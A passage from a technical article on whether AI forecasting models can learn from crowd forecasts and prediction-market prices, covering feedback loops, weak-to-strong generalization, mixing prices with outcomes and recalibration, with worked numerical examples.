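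These results also show how badly contamination, or knowledge of outcomes from training data, can mislead a developer. On the original 208 questions, the average of the five small models had a 35.8% higher Brier score than the average of the ten large commercial ones. On the 94 later questions, the gap was only 8.9%. A developer who wants to know whether AI traders improve a market therefore needs to test them on questions that resolved after their training data ended.

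Even at each model's training cutoff, Manifold's prices had Brier scores about half as high as the models'. But Douven's models couldn't search for news, while current AI traders usually can, so the gap may be much smaller now.

### Training on a price that models help to set

Suppose a developer trains a model on market prices, and copies of the model then trade in the same kind of market. The next model trains on prices that the first one helped to set. If w is the models' share of the influence on the price, the average error on a class of questions is

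price bias = (1 − w) × human bias + w × model bias

A model learns the average label, so the next model's bias will equal this price bias. If each new model replaces the previous one in the market, then after k rounds

model bias = human bias + wᵏ × (original model bias − human bias)

For example, suppose the original model is 10 points too high and people are 2 points too high. If models have 30% of the influence, the next three models will be 4.4, 2.7 and 2.2 points too high. If models have 90%, the errors will be 9.2, 8.5 and 7.8 points. If models alone set the price, the error will stay at 10 points however often the developer retrains.

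In this example, the loop can make correction very slow, though it doesn't make the error grow. Herding slows correction further. If people give equal weight to their own judgement and the last price, and models have half the influence on the price, only 25% of each new price comes from independent judgement. If people's own probability for some type of event rises from 30% to 60%, the price has only reached 47% after three rounds.

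The loop also makes a model look more accurate than it is. If the price is an equal mix of a model's forecast and people's forecasts, a model that is 20 points away from people's forecasts is only 10 points away from the price. A test like Levy's, which scored models by how closely they matched market prices, would miss much of the error if similar models had been trading in those markets. This can happen without any model trying to influence the price, though a reward based on the price could encourage that.

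AI traders can also make a label more accurate. Suppose people give a drug a 30% chance of approval, but a model reads an obscure regulatory filing and correctly estimates 60%. If it buys until the price reaches 45%, the label moves closer to the correct probability. A new model trained on many such prices, along with the filings, can learn how much the filings matter.

A model that is less accurate than people can still make the price more accurate if its errors differ enough from theirs. Suppose its typical error is 1.5 times theirs and the price is a simple average of the two forecasts. The price then has less error variance than people's forecasts alone if the correlation between the errors is below 0.25. At a correlation of 0.1 it has 11% less, and at 0.7 it has 34% more.

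*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a financial market and found that prices tracked the asset's true value more closely as language models made up more of the traders. The paper attributes this to agents sharing accurate information, but the models replaced traders who acted at random, which is a weak baseline. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which also used simulated markets, found that AI traders combined their private information less well when it had a more complex structure.

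Real markets have another safeguard, because traders who are often wrong lose money and influence. This works well for questions that resolve soon, such as tomorrow's temperature, but on a question about 2040 a biased model could keep its influence for years before the outcome costs it any money.

Spiro looked for signs that language models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After accounting for movement towards the eventual outcome, the crowd moved 0.23 points towards the models' forecast for every 10 points of difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.73 points, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size. It also compared forecasts from just before the launch with forecasts from a few months later, so it can't show how much people rely on AI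 now.

### How to detect the problem

The best protection against herding is to ask people for a forecast before showing them the crowd's. A platform can then let them update and save both answers. Once the questions resolve, the developer can check whether the average of the first forecasts or of the updated ones was more accurate, and use that average for later labels. Even the first forecasts aren't fully independent, since people may have read the same news or asked the same AI system.

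Begin and colleagues recommend that exchanges monitor the effective number of forecasters. Trading volume is a poor substitute because it includes artificial trades, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts. Columbia University researchers estimated that these trades made up an average of 25% of Polymarket's volume over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the share was 45% in sports and 17% in elections. The number of wallets is also a poor substitute because one trader can own several.

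The effective number also has to account for how much money each trader has. If trader i has a share wᵢ of the influence on the price, the variance formula becomes

variance = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σwᵢ²]

If one trader has half the influence and 100 others share the rest equally, their errors average out only about as well as those of four equally weighted traders (1 / 0.2525), even if all the errors are independent.

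The effective number measures how much independent judgement went into a price, not how good that judgement was. A low number isn't always a bad sign, because a few specialists can be more accurate than a large crowd. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found that markets with wider gaps between buying and selling prices had lower forecast errors, and suggests that these niche markets attract informed specialists.

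Platforms that know which accounts are bots can also publish a human-only aggregate. If the human forecast is 20% and the combined forecast is 35%, the developer knows that AI systems account for the difference and can later check which forecast was closer to the outcome. But a human-only aggregate may still reflect AI forecasts. Yann Riviere, a human forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI like another professional forecaster whose views help him improve his own.

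Crowd forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch are largely free of AI influence, but most of the questions they cover have now resolved, and current models may have memorized the answers. A developer who uses these forecasts as labels can't easily tell whether the model has learned to forecast or is recalling what happened.

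## Can a model trained only on crowd forecasts beat the crowd?

A model trained only on crowd forecasts can beat the crowd, because training pulls it towards the average label, and an average can be more accurate than the labels that went into it. Whether it does depends on what kind of mistakes the crowd makes and on whether the model or the crowd has better evidence. Lee and colleagues claim that a developer who trains only on market prices will find it difficult to build a model that beats the market.

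### Random errors average out

Suppose that many questions look alike to the model and that each has a true probability of 30%. The crowd's forecasts average 30%, but they typically miss by 10 points in either direction, depending on who answered. A perfect forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.21 on these questions. The crowd scores 0.21 + 0.10² = 0.22.

The model learns the average label. If the labels scatter by 10 points, its typical error after 100 such questions is one point, which adds only 0.0001 to its score. It therefore scores about 0.01 better than the labels it trained on, without seeing any outcomes. Superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project's last season beat ordinary forecasters by about 0.0225 on the same scale, so the improvement from removing a 10-point scatter is almost half that gap. Removing a 5-point scatter would improve the score by only 0.0025.

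The model gets this benefit only if it outputs the average. If the developer trains it to write the crowd's number as text, it learns the whole distribution of labels. A single answer sampled from that distribution varies as much as a single crowd forecast, so the score is 0.22 again. Averaging many sampled answers lowers it to about 0.21.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a similar effect in chess. They trained models only on the moves and results of online games between players rated below a fixed limit. They proved that a model that picks each move as often as the players did can't outperform the best of them, because it is a mixture of the players. But lowering a model's temperature makes it favour its most likely moves. This works like a majority vote, which filters out blunders that differ from player to player. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and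 up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

A chess model trained on games between players rated up to 1500 didn't get past 1500, and Zhang and colleagues found that the method needs enough variety in the training games. Gains as large as those in chess are also less likely in forecasting, because the chess models beat individual players, while a crowd median has already cancelled out many of its members' errors before training starts.

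The scatter also has to be error. If the crowd gives different forecasts to questions that look alike because it knows more about each one, averaging throws that knowledge away. When the crowd's errors are purely random, a fully trained model beats it only if

variance of the crowd's errors > variance of the true probability among look-alike questions

In the earlier drug example, the crowd had read the trial results and the model hadn't. The right-hand side was 0.0675, so the crowd's random errors would have to exceed 26 points for the model to beat it. A model that reads the same news as the crowd could beat it even if those errors were much smaller.

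### Systematic errors stay

If the crowd's forecasts for these 30% events instead average 35%, with the same 10-point scatter, the crowd's errors add 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125 to its Brier score. Training removes the 0.01 that comes from scatter and leaves the 0.0025 that comes from bias, so the model beats the crowd but still forecasts 5 points too high on every question.

The systematic errors a model learns from the crowd can be much larger than the random errors it averages out. For example, a ten-year market contract can trade at 30% when the event has no chance of happening, because traders don't want to lock up money to correct the price. A model that copies this price gets a Brier score of 0.09, when a forecast of 0% would score 0. Averaging out random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points improves the expected score by only 0.01.

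*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of random and systematic label errors. A simple student classifier was trained on science questions with known answers, using sets of labels that were wrong equally often. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels came from a teacher that used a subset of the student's input features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake, the student hardly improved on the teacher. When random errors were added to that teacher's labels, the student was about as accurate as the teacher had been without them, so training removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

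In another test, the longest questions had wrong labels, and the student learned this error much faster than it learned the mistakes of an ordinary weak model. The biases of real crowds often correlate with features that are just as easy to detect, such as the topic, the closing date or the word "occupation" in a question about AI.

### Evidence that only the model has

Copying the crowd hurts accuracy most when the model has useful evidence that the crowd ignores. Suppose the crowd forecasts 30% for every question in some class. For each question, the model also has an obscure regulatory filing, which is favourable in 40% of cases and unfavourable in the rest. The true probability is 60% after a favourable filing and 10% after an unfavourable one. The crowd is perfectly calibrated, because 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

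| | Favourable filing | Unfavourable filing | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the crowd (30%) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Use the filing (60% or 10%) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Using the filing improves the Brier score by 0.06. But if the reward is the negative squared distance from the crowd's forecast, using the filing reduces the reward by 0.09 after a favourable filing and 0.04 after an unfavourable one, an expected reduction of 0.06. The improvement and the penalty are equal whenever the crowd is calibrated, because both equal the variance of the true probability around the crowd's forecast. So the more the extra evidence improves the forecast, the more strongly training discourages the model from using it.

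A model trained on crowd forecasts can beat the crowd if the crowd sometimes notices the filing. Suppose the crowd notices it on a quarter of the questions, where it gives the correct 60% or 10%, and says 30% on the rest. The average label is then 37.5% after a favourable filing and 25% after an unfavourable one. A model that learns these averages has a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.195 for the crowd.

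The model beats the crowd because it uses the filing a little on every question, while the crowd uses it fully on a few and ignores it on most. Whether the crowd read the filing is a form of random error, which averages out. The crowd still does better on the questions where it did read the filing, scoring 0.15. The model's overall score is much worse than 0.15 because it has learned the average weight the crowd gives to filings, which is a quarter of what it should be.

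If no forecaster uses the filing, the labels don't reflect it. A model can then use the filing only if it had the relevant knowledge before training and retains it afterward. Researchers have studied this possibility outside forecasting.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since no such systems existed, they used a small language model as a stand-in for the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this three-step design as one that later work adopted. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

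gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the large model trained on correct answers.

The students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. On predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

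The students probably succeeded because the large model had already learned much of what it needed before it saw any labels, so the weak labels mostly showed it which task to do. This is consistent with the mathematics of the filing example, which assumes that training runs to completion. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data a student should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. In their experiments, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they learned their teachers' errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

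They also tried a confidence loss, which gives the student credit for sticking to its own answer when the teacher disagrees. Write q for the teacher's label, f for the student's answer and h for that answer rounded to a definite yes or no. With CE as the log loss from the first section and α as a weight between 0 and 1, the loss is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, q) + α × CE(f, h)

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was not much larger than the teacher.

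Students also sometimes outdo their teachers in distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's outputs. But in the two examples that Burns and colleagues discuss, by Furlanello and colleagues (2018) and Xie and colleagues (2020), the student also had access to correct answers, so those results don't show what a student can do with the teacher's labels alone. Distillation research has a more relevant finding, that models are surprisingly bad at copying other models even when they are large enough to do it. Burns and colleagues similarly found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did.

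Research on learning from noisy labels is of limited help here because much of it deals with labels that are wrong at random, while a weak teacher's errors depend on the example. Some methods, such as the surrogate scoring rules in the second section, model the errors and correct for them, but they require a good estimate of the error rates.

### When disagreeing with the teacher is a good sign

Charikar and colleagues (2024) related a student's improvement to how far it ends up from its teacher, a quantity they call misfit. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites this work as a reason to filter out harmful labels. For squared error, and under certain conditions on what the student can learn, the result is

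student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student and the teacher. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), one of several theory papers listed in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), extended the analysis beyond squared error.

The crowd with the 5-point bias and 10-point scatter fits this result. The teacher's error of 0.0125 minus the misfit of 0.01 equals the student's error of 0.0025. In the filing example, where the crowd always says 30%, the student can match every label exactly, so the misfit is zero and the student does not improve on the crowd.

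One condition is that the model must be able to represent the truth, which fails when the crowd has information that the model can't see. In the drug example, the misfit was 0.0675, and the model was worse than the crowd by exactly that amount. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of a model's disagreement with the crowd whether the model has improved on its labels or is missing information.

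### Do these results carry over to forecasting?

Like the strong student, a large language model can make predictions before anyone trains it to forecast. Brief training on crowd forecasts might teach it the format and the calibration without removing everything else it has learned. But there are several reasons to expect smaller gains.

A model can probably imitate a crowd of people more easily than it can imitate a small language model, because internet training data contains many human opinions. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may copy human errors more readily than their students copied weak models. They tested the extreme case by adding the teacher's answer to every question. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 80% to about 5%. A news article that quotes the betting odds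 similarly gives a forecasting model the crowd's answer, so a developer who hopes to beat the market has to keep prices out of the articles as well as the question.

The confidence loss is a poor fit for forecasting. The language tasks had definite answers, so rounding the student's answer to yes or no usually improved it. But suppose an event has a 30% chance, the crowd correctly says 30%, and the loss rounds the model's answer to no. With α at 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 0% = 15%. That adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score, more than twice the reduction from averaging out a 10-point scatter.

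A more cautious method is to mix the crowd's forecast with the model's forecast from before training. In the example where the crowd always says 30%, an equal mix gives labels of 45% after favourable filings and 20% after unfavourable ones. If the model's forecasts are right, its score improves from 0.21 to 0.165. If the filings are worthless and every event has a 30% chance, the score worsens to 0.225. The possible gain, 0.045, is three times the possible loss, so the mix is worth trying if the model's forecasts have more than a one-in-four chance of being right. Without outcomes, the developer has little basis for judging that chance.

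Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report a more elaborate version of this idea, on the task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. One of their methods combines the strong model's initial view with an estimate of how often the teacher is wrong on examples of that kind. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 60% chance of being the better one, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher chooses B in 30% of the cases where A is better and in 80% of the cases where B is, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

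(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 36%

The student then trains on 36% instead of the teacher's answer. This method recovered 78% of the gap, and another recovered 97%. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods by hand, and the best of those recovered 23%. Nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found the new methods in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct answers, so they were choosing among methods by outcome even though each student trained on weak labels. A developer with questions about 2040 wouldn't have those scores. The 78% method also did much worse in a larger test. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could be noise. They think the strong model's initial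 preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

In forecasting, the method would also share a weakness of the surrogate scores, because errors that the model and the crowd have in common would count as evidence of reliability.

*Trust Functions* uses a model's internal activity to decide which weak labels to trust. It reports that students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct answers, and that weak labels do far more damage when the test questions differ from the training questions. Crowd-trained forecasters will often face such a difference when they answer long-range questions. Deciding which labels to trust is also harder when the labels are probabilities, because a 30% forecast isn't simply right or wrong.

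### What forecasting experiments have tested

Levy's experiment with Polymarket prices comes closest to a direct test, but it used prices for scoring as well as training, so a model that had learned to beat the market would have looked worse than one that copied it. In the filing example, a model that copies the crowd's 30% has a log loss of 0.61 against the crowd's forecast, while a model that correctly uses the filings has a worse loss of 0.78.

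A proper test would be to train a model on crowd forecasts alone, wait for a set of new questions to resolve, and compare the model's Brier score with the crowd's for forecasts made on the same dates. None of the training experiments described so far did this. The projects that scored their models against outcomes also trained on outcomes, so any improvement in those models doesn't show how much a model can learn from crowd forecasts alone.

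The test would need about 670 independent questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, supposing again that the events have a 30% chance and the crowd's forecasts scatter by 10 points. A fully trained model's Brier score would then be better than the crowd's by 0.01 on average, but the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.093, nine times the average gain. Levy used 128 questions to measure progress, which would be too few to detect an advantage this small even with the right scoring.

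The test should also include both the crowd's forecast and the model's forecast from before training. If the trained model beats the crowd but does worse than it did before training, it has lost knowledge by learning from the labels. Comparing it with the crowd alone would make the training look successful.

### Gains that don't depend on beating the crowd

Developers still have good reasons to train on crowd forecasts, even though doing so limits a model's accuracy on each question. Lee and colleagues say that one of the main motives for building AI forecasters is to extend the accuracy of prediction markets to a wider range of questions. A model slightly less accurate than a market would be is still useful for the many questions that have no market, although the limit on its accuracy there is unknown because there are no crowd forecasts to compare it with.

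A model that is only as accurate as the crowd can still beat the displayed market price by reacting to news faster. If news raises the true probability from 30% to 60% and a quiet market takes a day to react, the stale price adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score for that day. A model that has learned how crowds eventually respond to such news can answer 60% immediately. If prices were this stale one day in nine, the model's average advantage would be 0.01, the same as the gain from averaging out a 10-point scatter.

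A developer can also improve on crowd forecasts without using outcomes by making them consistent with each other. Suppose separate markets put a candidate's chance of winning at 60% and of not winning at 50%. These should add up to 100%, so the developer lowers each by five points, to 55% and 45%. This reduces the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005 whether the candidate wins (from 0.410 to 0.405) or loses (from 0.610 to 0.605).

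Training on crowd forecasts doesn't automatically produce this consistency, because the labels can contradict one another, and Lee and colleagues report that language models are often inconsistent too. They describe a tournament winner whose system improved its forecasts by considering related possibilities. When the question was whether the economy would shrink in the autumn, for instance, the system considered the winter and summer too. They also cite ten rules for testing whether a model's probabilities are consistent, which can be used before the questions resolve. As Levy points out, a model can pass such tests without making useful forecasts. If a model answers 50% to every question, its probabilities for a question and its opposite always add up to 100%, but they give the user no information.

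## How can later prices and resolved outcomes correct the label?

Training averages out a crowd's random errors but keeps its bias. To remove the bias, a developer needs evidence about where the crowd goes wrong. Resolved questions provide some, because the developer can compare the forecast with the outcome. Open questions can also provide some, because the crowd updates its forecast as news arrives and the developer can compare the earlier forecast with the later one.

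### Mixing the price with the outcome

The simplest correction is to train on a mixture of the two labels. With q for the price, o for the outcome and α for a weight between 0 and 1,

target = α × q + (1 − α) × o

Suppose that the price is 35% and α is 0.3. The target is 80.5% if the event happens and 10.5% if it doesn't.

Training on this target has the same effect as training on both labels at once and weighting the two losses. For squared error,

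α(f − q)² + (1 − α)(f − o)² = (f − target)² + α(1 − α)(q − o)²

and the last term doesn't depend on the forecast f.

Outcomes have no bias, so if the price has a bias of b, the mixture has a bias of αb. Its noise comes from both labels. Using the third section's notation, where p is the true probability, s is the size of the price's random error and N is the number of comparable questions, the expected squared error is

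α²b² + [α²s² + (1 − α)² p(1 − p)] / N

This is smallest when

α = p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + s² + N b²]

The more comparable questions there are, the less weight the price should get. In the earlier example of 30% events that the crowd puts at 35% on average, with 5 points of scatter, the typical errors are:

| Comparable questions | Best weight on the price | Prices alone | Outcomes alone | Best mixture |
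|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 7.1 points | 46 points | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 88% | 5.2 points | 14 points | 4.9 points |
| 83 | 50% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 8% | 5.0 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

Mixing helps most near the break-even point, where it cuts the error by almost a third. The formula assumes the price's random error is unrelated to the outcome. If the crowd knows more than the model, prices tend to be high on questions that resolve yes, so the two labels' noise cancels less well. Developers also won't know b in advance, so in practice they have to try several weights and keep the one that does best on resolved questions held back from training.

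### A test on company takeovers

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on such a mixture to predict whether announced takeovers would go through. After a company agrees to be bought, its shares usually trade a little below the offer price because the deal might fail. Investors who buy the shares collect the difference if the deal closes and lose money if it collapses.

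There is no prediction market for most takeovers, so the team worked out a probability from the share price:

probability = (S − S_fail) / (S_deal − S_fail)

S is today's share price, S_deal is what a share will be worth if the deal goes through, and S_fail is the expected price if it doesn't. For a cash offer, S_deal is the offer, discounted for the expected wait. S_fail starts from the average price over the 20 days before the announcement and then moves with the stock market.

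Suppose a buyer offers $50 a share, worth $49 today after discounting. The shares averaged $39 before the announcement, and the market hasn't moved since. If they now trade at $47, the implied probability that the deal closes is (47 − 39)/(49 − 39), or 80%. Discounting the offer corrects for the time investors' money is locked up, which distorts prices in long-dated prediction markets. But the $39 used for S_fail, the share price if the deal fails, is an estimate. If the shares would fall only to $43, the same $47 price implies 67%. Jajal and colleagues acknowledge that prices after failed deals vary a lot.

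The training target for the probability of failure was

target = α × (1 − probability from the share price 7 days later) + (1 − α) × (1 if the deal failed, otherwise 0)

The seven-day delay avoids the noisy trading just after an announcement. The price's weight, α, is 0.3 on the day of the announcement and declines smoothly to zero as the deal approaches its resolution. If the share price a week after the announcement implies an 80% chance that the deal closes, the target probability of failure is 0.3 × 20% = 6% for a deal that closes and 6% + 70% = 76% for one that fails. When α has fallen to 0.1, the same price gives targets of 2% and 92%. The outcome gets most of the weight from the start because the team used the price to keep the model from becoming overconfident, not as the main source of information.

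The model also learned from written reports. Another language model, given the outcome of each deal, picked out the evidence that had mattered and wrote a report using only information available on the forecast date. Jajal and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,244 deals announced up to January 2025, then tested it on 404 deals announced in 42 countries between February and December 2025.

Only about 14% of the test deals failed, so the team used a class-balanced Brier score, which gives failures and successes half the weight each. The score splits into a calibration error and a remainder, which is lower when a forecaster better separates deals that succeed from deals that fail.

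| Forecast | Class-balanced Brier score | Calibration error | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated share-price probability | 0.199 | 0.016 | 0.183 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o trained without the price | 0.181 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o trained on the mixture | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.112 |

The trained model beat the market because it was much better at telling deals apart, but the untrained GPT-4o was already as good at that when it read the same research. Training on the mixture mainly improved calibration. Removing the price from the target eliminated most of that improvement and made the score worse by 0.030, while removing half the training deals made it worse by 0.026. The trained model also didn't simply copy the market, since its forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the share-price probabilities, up from 0.30 before training.

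The class-balanced score isn't a proper score for the real probability. With these weights, a forecaster who believes a deal has a 10% chance of failing gets the best expected score by forecasting about 40%. A good score therefore doesn't show that deals the system gives a 10% chance of failing fail about 10% of the time. About 58 failed deals also determine half of the score.

The comparison without the price shows that prices can improve training on outcomes, but it doesn't show how the mixture compares with prices alone. The domain is also narrow. Jajal and colleagues built the system to help investors and left out small deals, such as those worth less than $1 billion. The remaining takeovers have hundreds of pages of documents and a share price that moves daily, and they typically close within months.

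### Choosing reasoning that beats the crowd

A developer can also use the outcome to decide which of a model's own answers to train on. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two language models write 16 forecasts, with reasoning, for each training question at each of several dates. They kept a forecast only if its Brier score was better than the crowd's.

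On its own, this rule would train the model to be overconfident. If the crowd says 60% and the event happens, a forecast of 100% beats the crowd by the most, whatever the reasoning behind it. So the team also discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's, which leaves those between 60% and 75% in this example. They then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's, so the final targets lie between 60% and 67.5%. Of 73,632 pieces of reasoning, 13,253 passed, and the team trained GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent because its budget was limited.

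These targets hardly correct the crowd's numbers. Suppose the crowd says 35% and the surviving forecasts are typically 8 points away, which averaging with the crowd's forecast reduces to 4. The target is then 39% if the event happens and 31% if it doesn't. If the same number of forecasts survive either way, the average target is 33.4% when the true probability is 30%, and 34.2% when it is 40%. A 10-point difference in the true probability moves the average target by 0.8 points, compared with 7 points for a mixture with α at 0.3.

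The rule mostly affects which arguments the model learns to imitate, and that depends heavily on luck. When a 30% event happens, the rule keeps the arguments that leaned towards yes, including the bad ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns of a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a single outcome can reward reasoning that explains the result instead of reasoning that the evidence supported at the time.

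The full system, which averaged forecasts from trained and untrained models, had a Brier score of 0.179 on the test questions, a modest improvement over 0.186 with the untrained model alone. The crowd scored 0.149.

### The crowd's later forecast

Neither of these methods works until a question resolves. Lee and colleagues suggest using a later crowd forecast as the label, because it is available before the outcome. This would help in cases like the spacecraft launch they simulated, which depends on an earlier test.

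Suppose that the test succeeds 60% of the time, and that the launch succeeds 90% of the time after a good test and 20% of the time after a bad one. Before the test, the probability of a successful launch is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

Now suppose the crowd makes two mistakes. It gives the test a 40% chance of success when the true chance is 60%, and it thinks a good test means an 85% chance of a successful launch. The price before the test is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 20% = 46%. After the test, the price is either 85% or 20%, and it averages 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 20% = 59%. The later price no longer includes the crowd's mistake about the test, because everyone has seen the result, but it still includes the mistake about the launch.

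| Label | Average over many launches | Bias | Typical scatter | Most accurate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price before the test | 46% | −16 points | 0 points | 1 to 4 launches |
| Price after the test | 59% | −3 points | 32 points | 5 to 149 launches |
| Outcome | 62% | 0 points | 49 points | 150 launches or more |

The later price keeps most of the outcome's accuracy with much less noise, because it leaves out the luck that comes after the test. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the later price was most useful when there were a moderate number of similar events and the crowd was bad at predicting the intermediate step.

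### Why a good price doesn't drift

A later price can be a fair label for an earlier question because a well-calibrated price has no predictable direction. If the crowd had made no mistakes, the price would start at 62% and move to 90% in 60% of cases and to 20% in the rest, which averages 62%. In general, if each price is the probability of the event given what is known at the time, then

E[later price | information at the earlier date] = earlier price

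The law of total expectation applies here, as in the drug example. News moves the price, but the average move is zero, so training on the later price adds noise but no bias.

In that ideal case, though, the earlier price is a better label, since it is just as unbiased and less noisy. The later price is only worth using if the earlier one contained an error that news has since corrected. In the launch example, the price rises from 46% to 59% on average, so anyone who buys before the test makes an average of 13 cents per contract. A predictable rise like this is evidence that the earlier price was wrong, and a developer can look for it before any question resolves. If the price changes have a standard deviation of 32 points, a 13-point average rise across 25 similar launches would be about two standard errors from zero.

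Training on later prices doesn't correct errors that persist from one date to the next. Because betting against a ten-year contract ties up money until it resolves, the contract can trade at up to 32% even if the event won't happen. A month later that ceiling is only 0.2 points lower, so training on the later price would remove almost none of the error.

A later price improves the label only slightly on questions where little news arrives. In Jia and colleagues' data on Polymarket basketball games, the prices' Brier score improved only from 0.2047 to 0.1999 between 24 hours and one hour before the game.

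Lee and colleagues also suggest using a later price when it has moved a long way and is now close to 0% or 100%, since it is then almost an outcome. This is risky for questions with a deadline. Suppose 100 questions like the fusion one each have a 12% chance of a yes by 2040, and four of the events happen within five years. Those four prices jump to 100%, while the other 96 drift down to about 8%. A developer who keeps only the extreme prices trains on four labels, all yes. If the developer keeps all 100 prices, the labels average 12%, which is correct.

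### Learning from the model's own later forecast

Reinforcement-learning researchers call a similar idea temporal-difference learning. The learner moves an early prediction towards its own later prediction, without waiting for the final result. For example, a program that predicts on Monday whether it will rain on Saturday can learn from its Tuesday prediction, which uses one more day of weather data.

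Lee and colleagues propose the same approach for questions with no market. The model answers a question using only the articles available in January, then answers it again using those available in June, and the June answer becomes the label for the January one. Although both answers come from the same model, the June answer is useful as a label because it draws on five more months of news.

The weakness is that the January forecast inherits any bias in the June one. In the weather example, Saturday's weather corrects Friday's prediction, and over many weeks the correction reaches Monday's. For a question about 2040, no outcome will correct the last forecast in the chain for years. A developer could first train the model on outcomes for questions that resolve soon, and hope that the accuracy carries over to longer-range ones.

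Once a question has resolved, its outcome can be used as the label instead of a later price. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model on forecasts made at several dates before the same event and scores all of them against its outcome. This improved forecasting on two benchmarks, partly because the model gathered better evidence and partly because it reported better probabilities. The outcome is an unbiased label at every date, whereas a later price carries any bias in the market. But chance in that one outcome affects the score of every forecast for the question, so forecasts at five dates contain much less information than forecasts on five separate questions.

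### Correcting labels on open questions

Recalibration uses outcomes from one set of questions to correct labels on another. The developer compares past crowd forecasts with how often the events happened, fits a curve that converts forecasts into observed frequencies, and applies it to open questions. If events that the crowd put at 35% happened 30% of the time, an open question at 35% gets a label of 30%.

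A common curve is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the forecast, log(p / (1 − p)), by a constant and adds another:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + c

When c is zero, this is the extremising formula from the first section, with exponent a. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, tested how well such corrections transfer from one set of questions to another. The corrections were applied to the system's own forecasts, but a developer correcting a crowd's forecasts would face the same problem.

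They used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data. Without any correction, the Brier score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, so it adapts more closely to the questions it was fitted on. When fitted on a different benchmark, it kept about a seventh of its benefit, while Platt scaling kept about half. Multiplying the log-odds by a fixed √3, a value proposed in earlier research, scored 0.1076, almost as good as fitting the multiplier on the same benchmark.

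The exponent that most improved the median superforecaster forecast on these questions was 1.72. On the fusion question, whose outcome won't be known until 2040, it would turn the 12% forecast into 3%, while the Good Judgment Project's exponent for elite teams gave 7%.

A curve can also fail when the topic changes. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Kalshi events priced at 75% happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. If a developer pooled equal numbers of both, the curve would adjust 75% to 79%, which is 10 points too low for politics and 10 points too high for weather.

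The same study's longest time category covers every trade made more than a month before the market closed. A curve fitted on that category applies the same correction to prices five weeks and three years from resolution, even though prices further from resolution were more compressed towards 50%. A developer who wants to recalibrate ten-year labels has to guess how that pattern continues. Fitting a curve on one-month forecasts and testing it on six-month ones would catch a curve that fails early, but passing the test would be little evidence that the curve works at ten years. The test should use only questions whose deadlines have passed, because otherwise questions that resolved yes early will be overrepresented.

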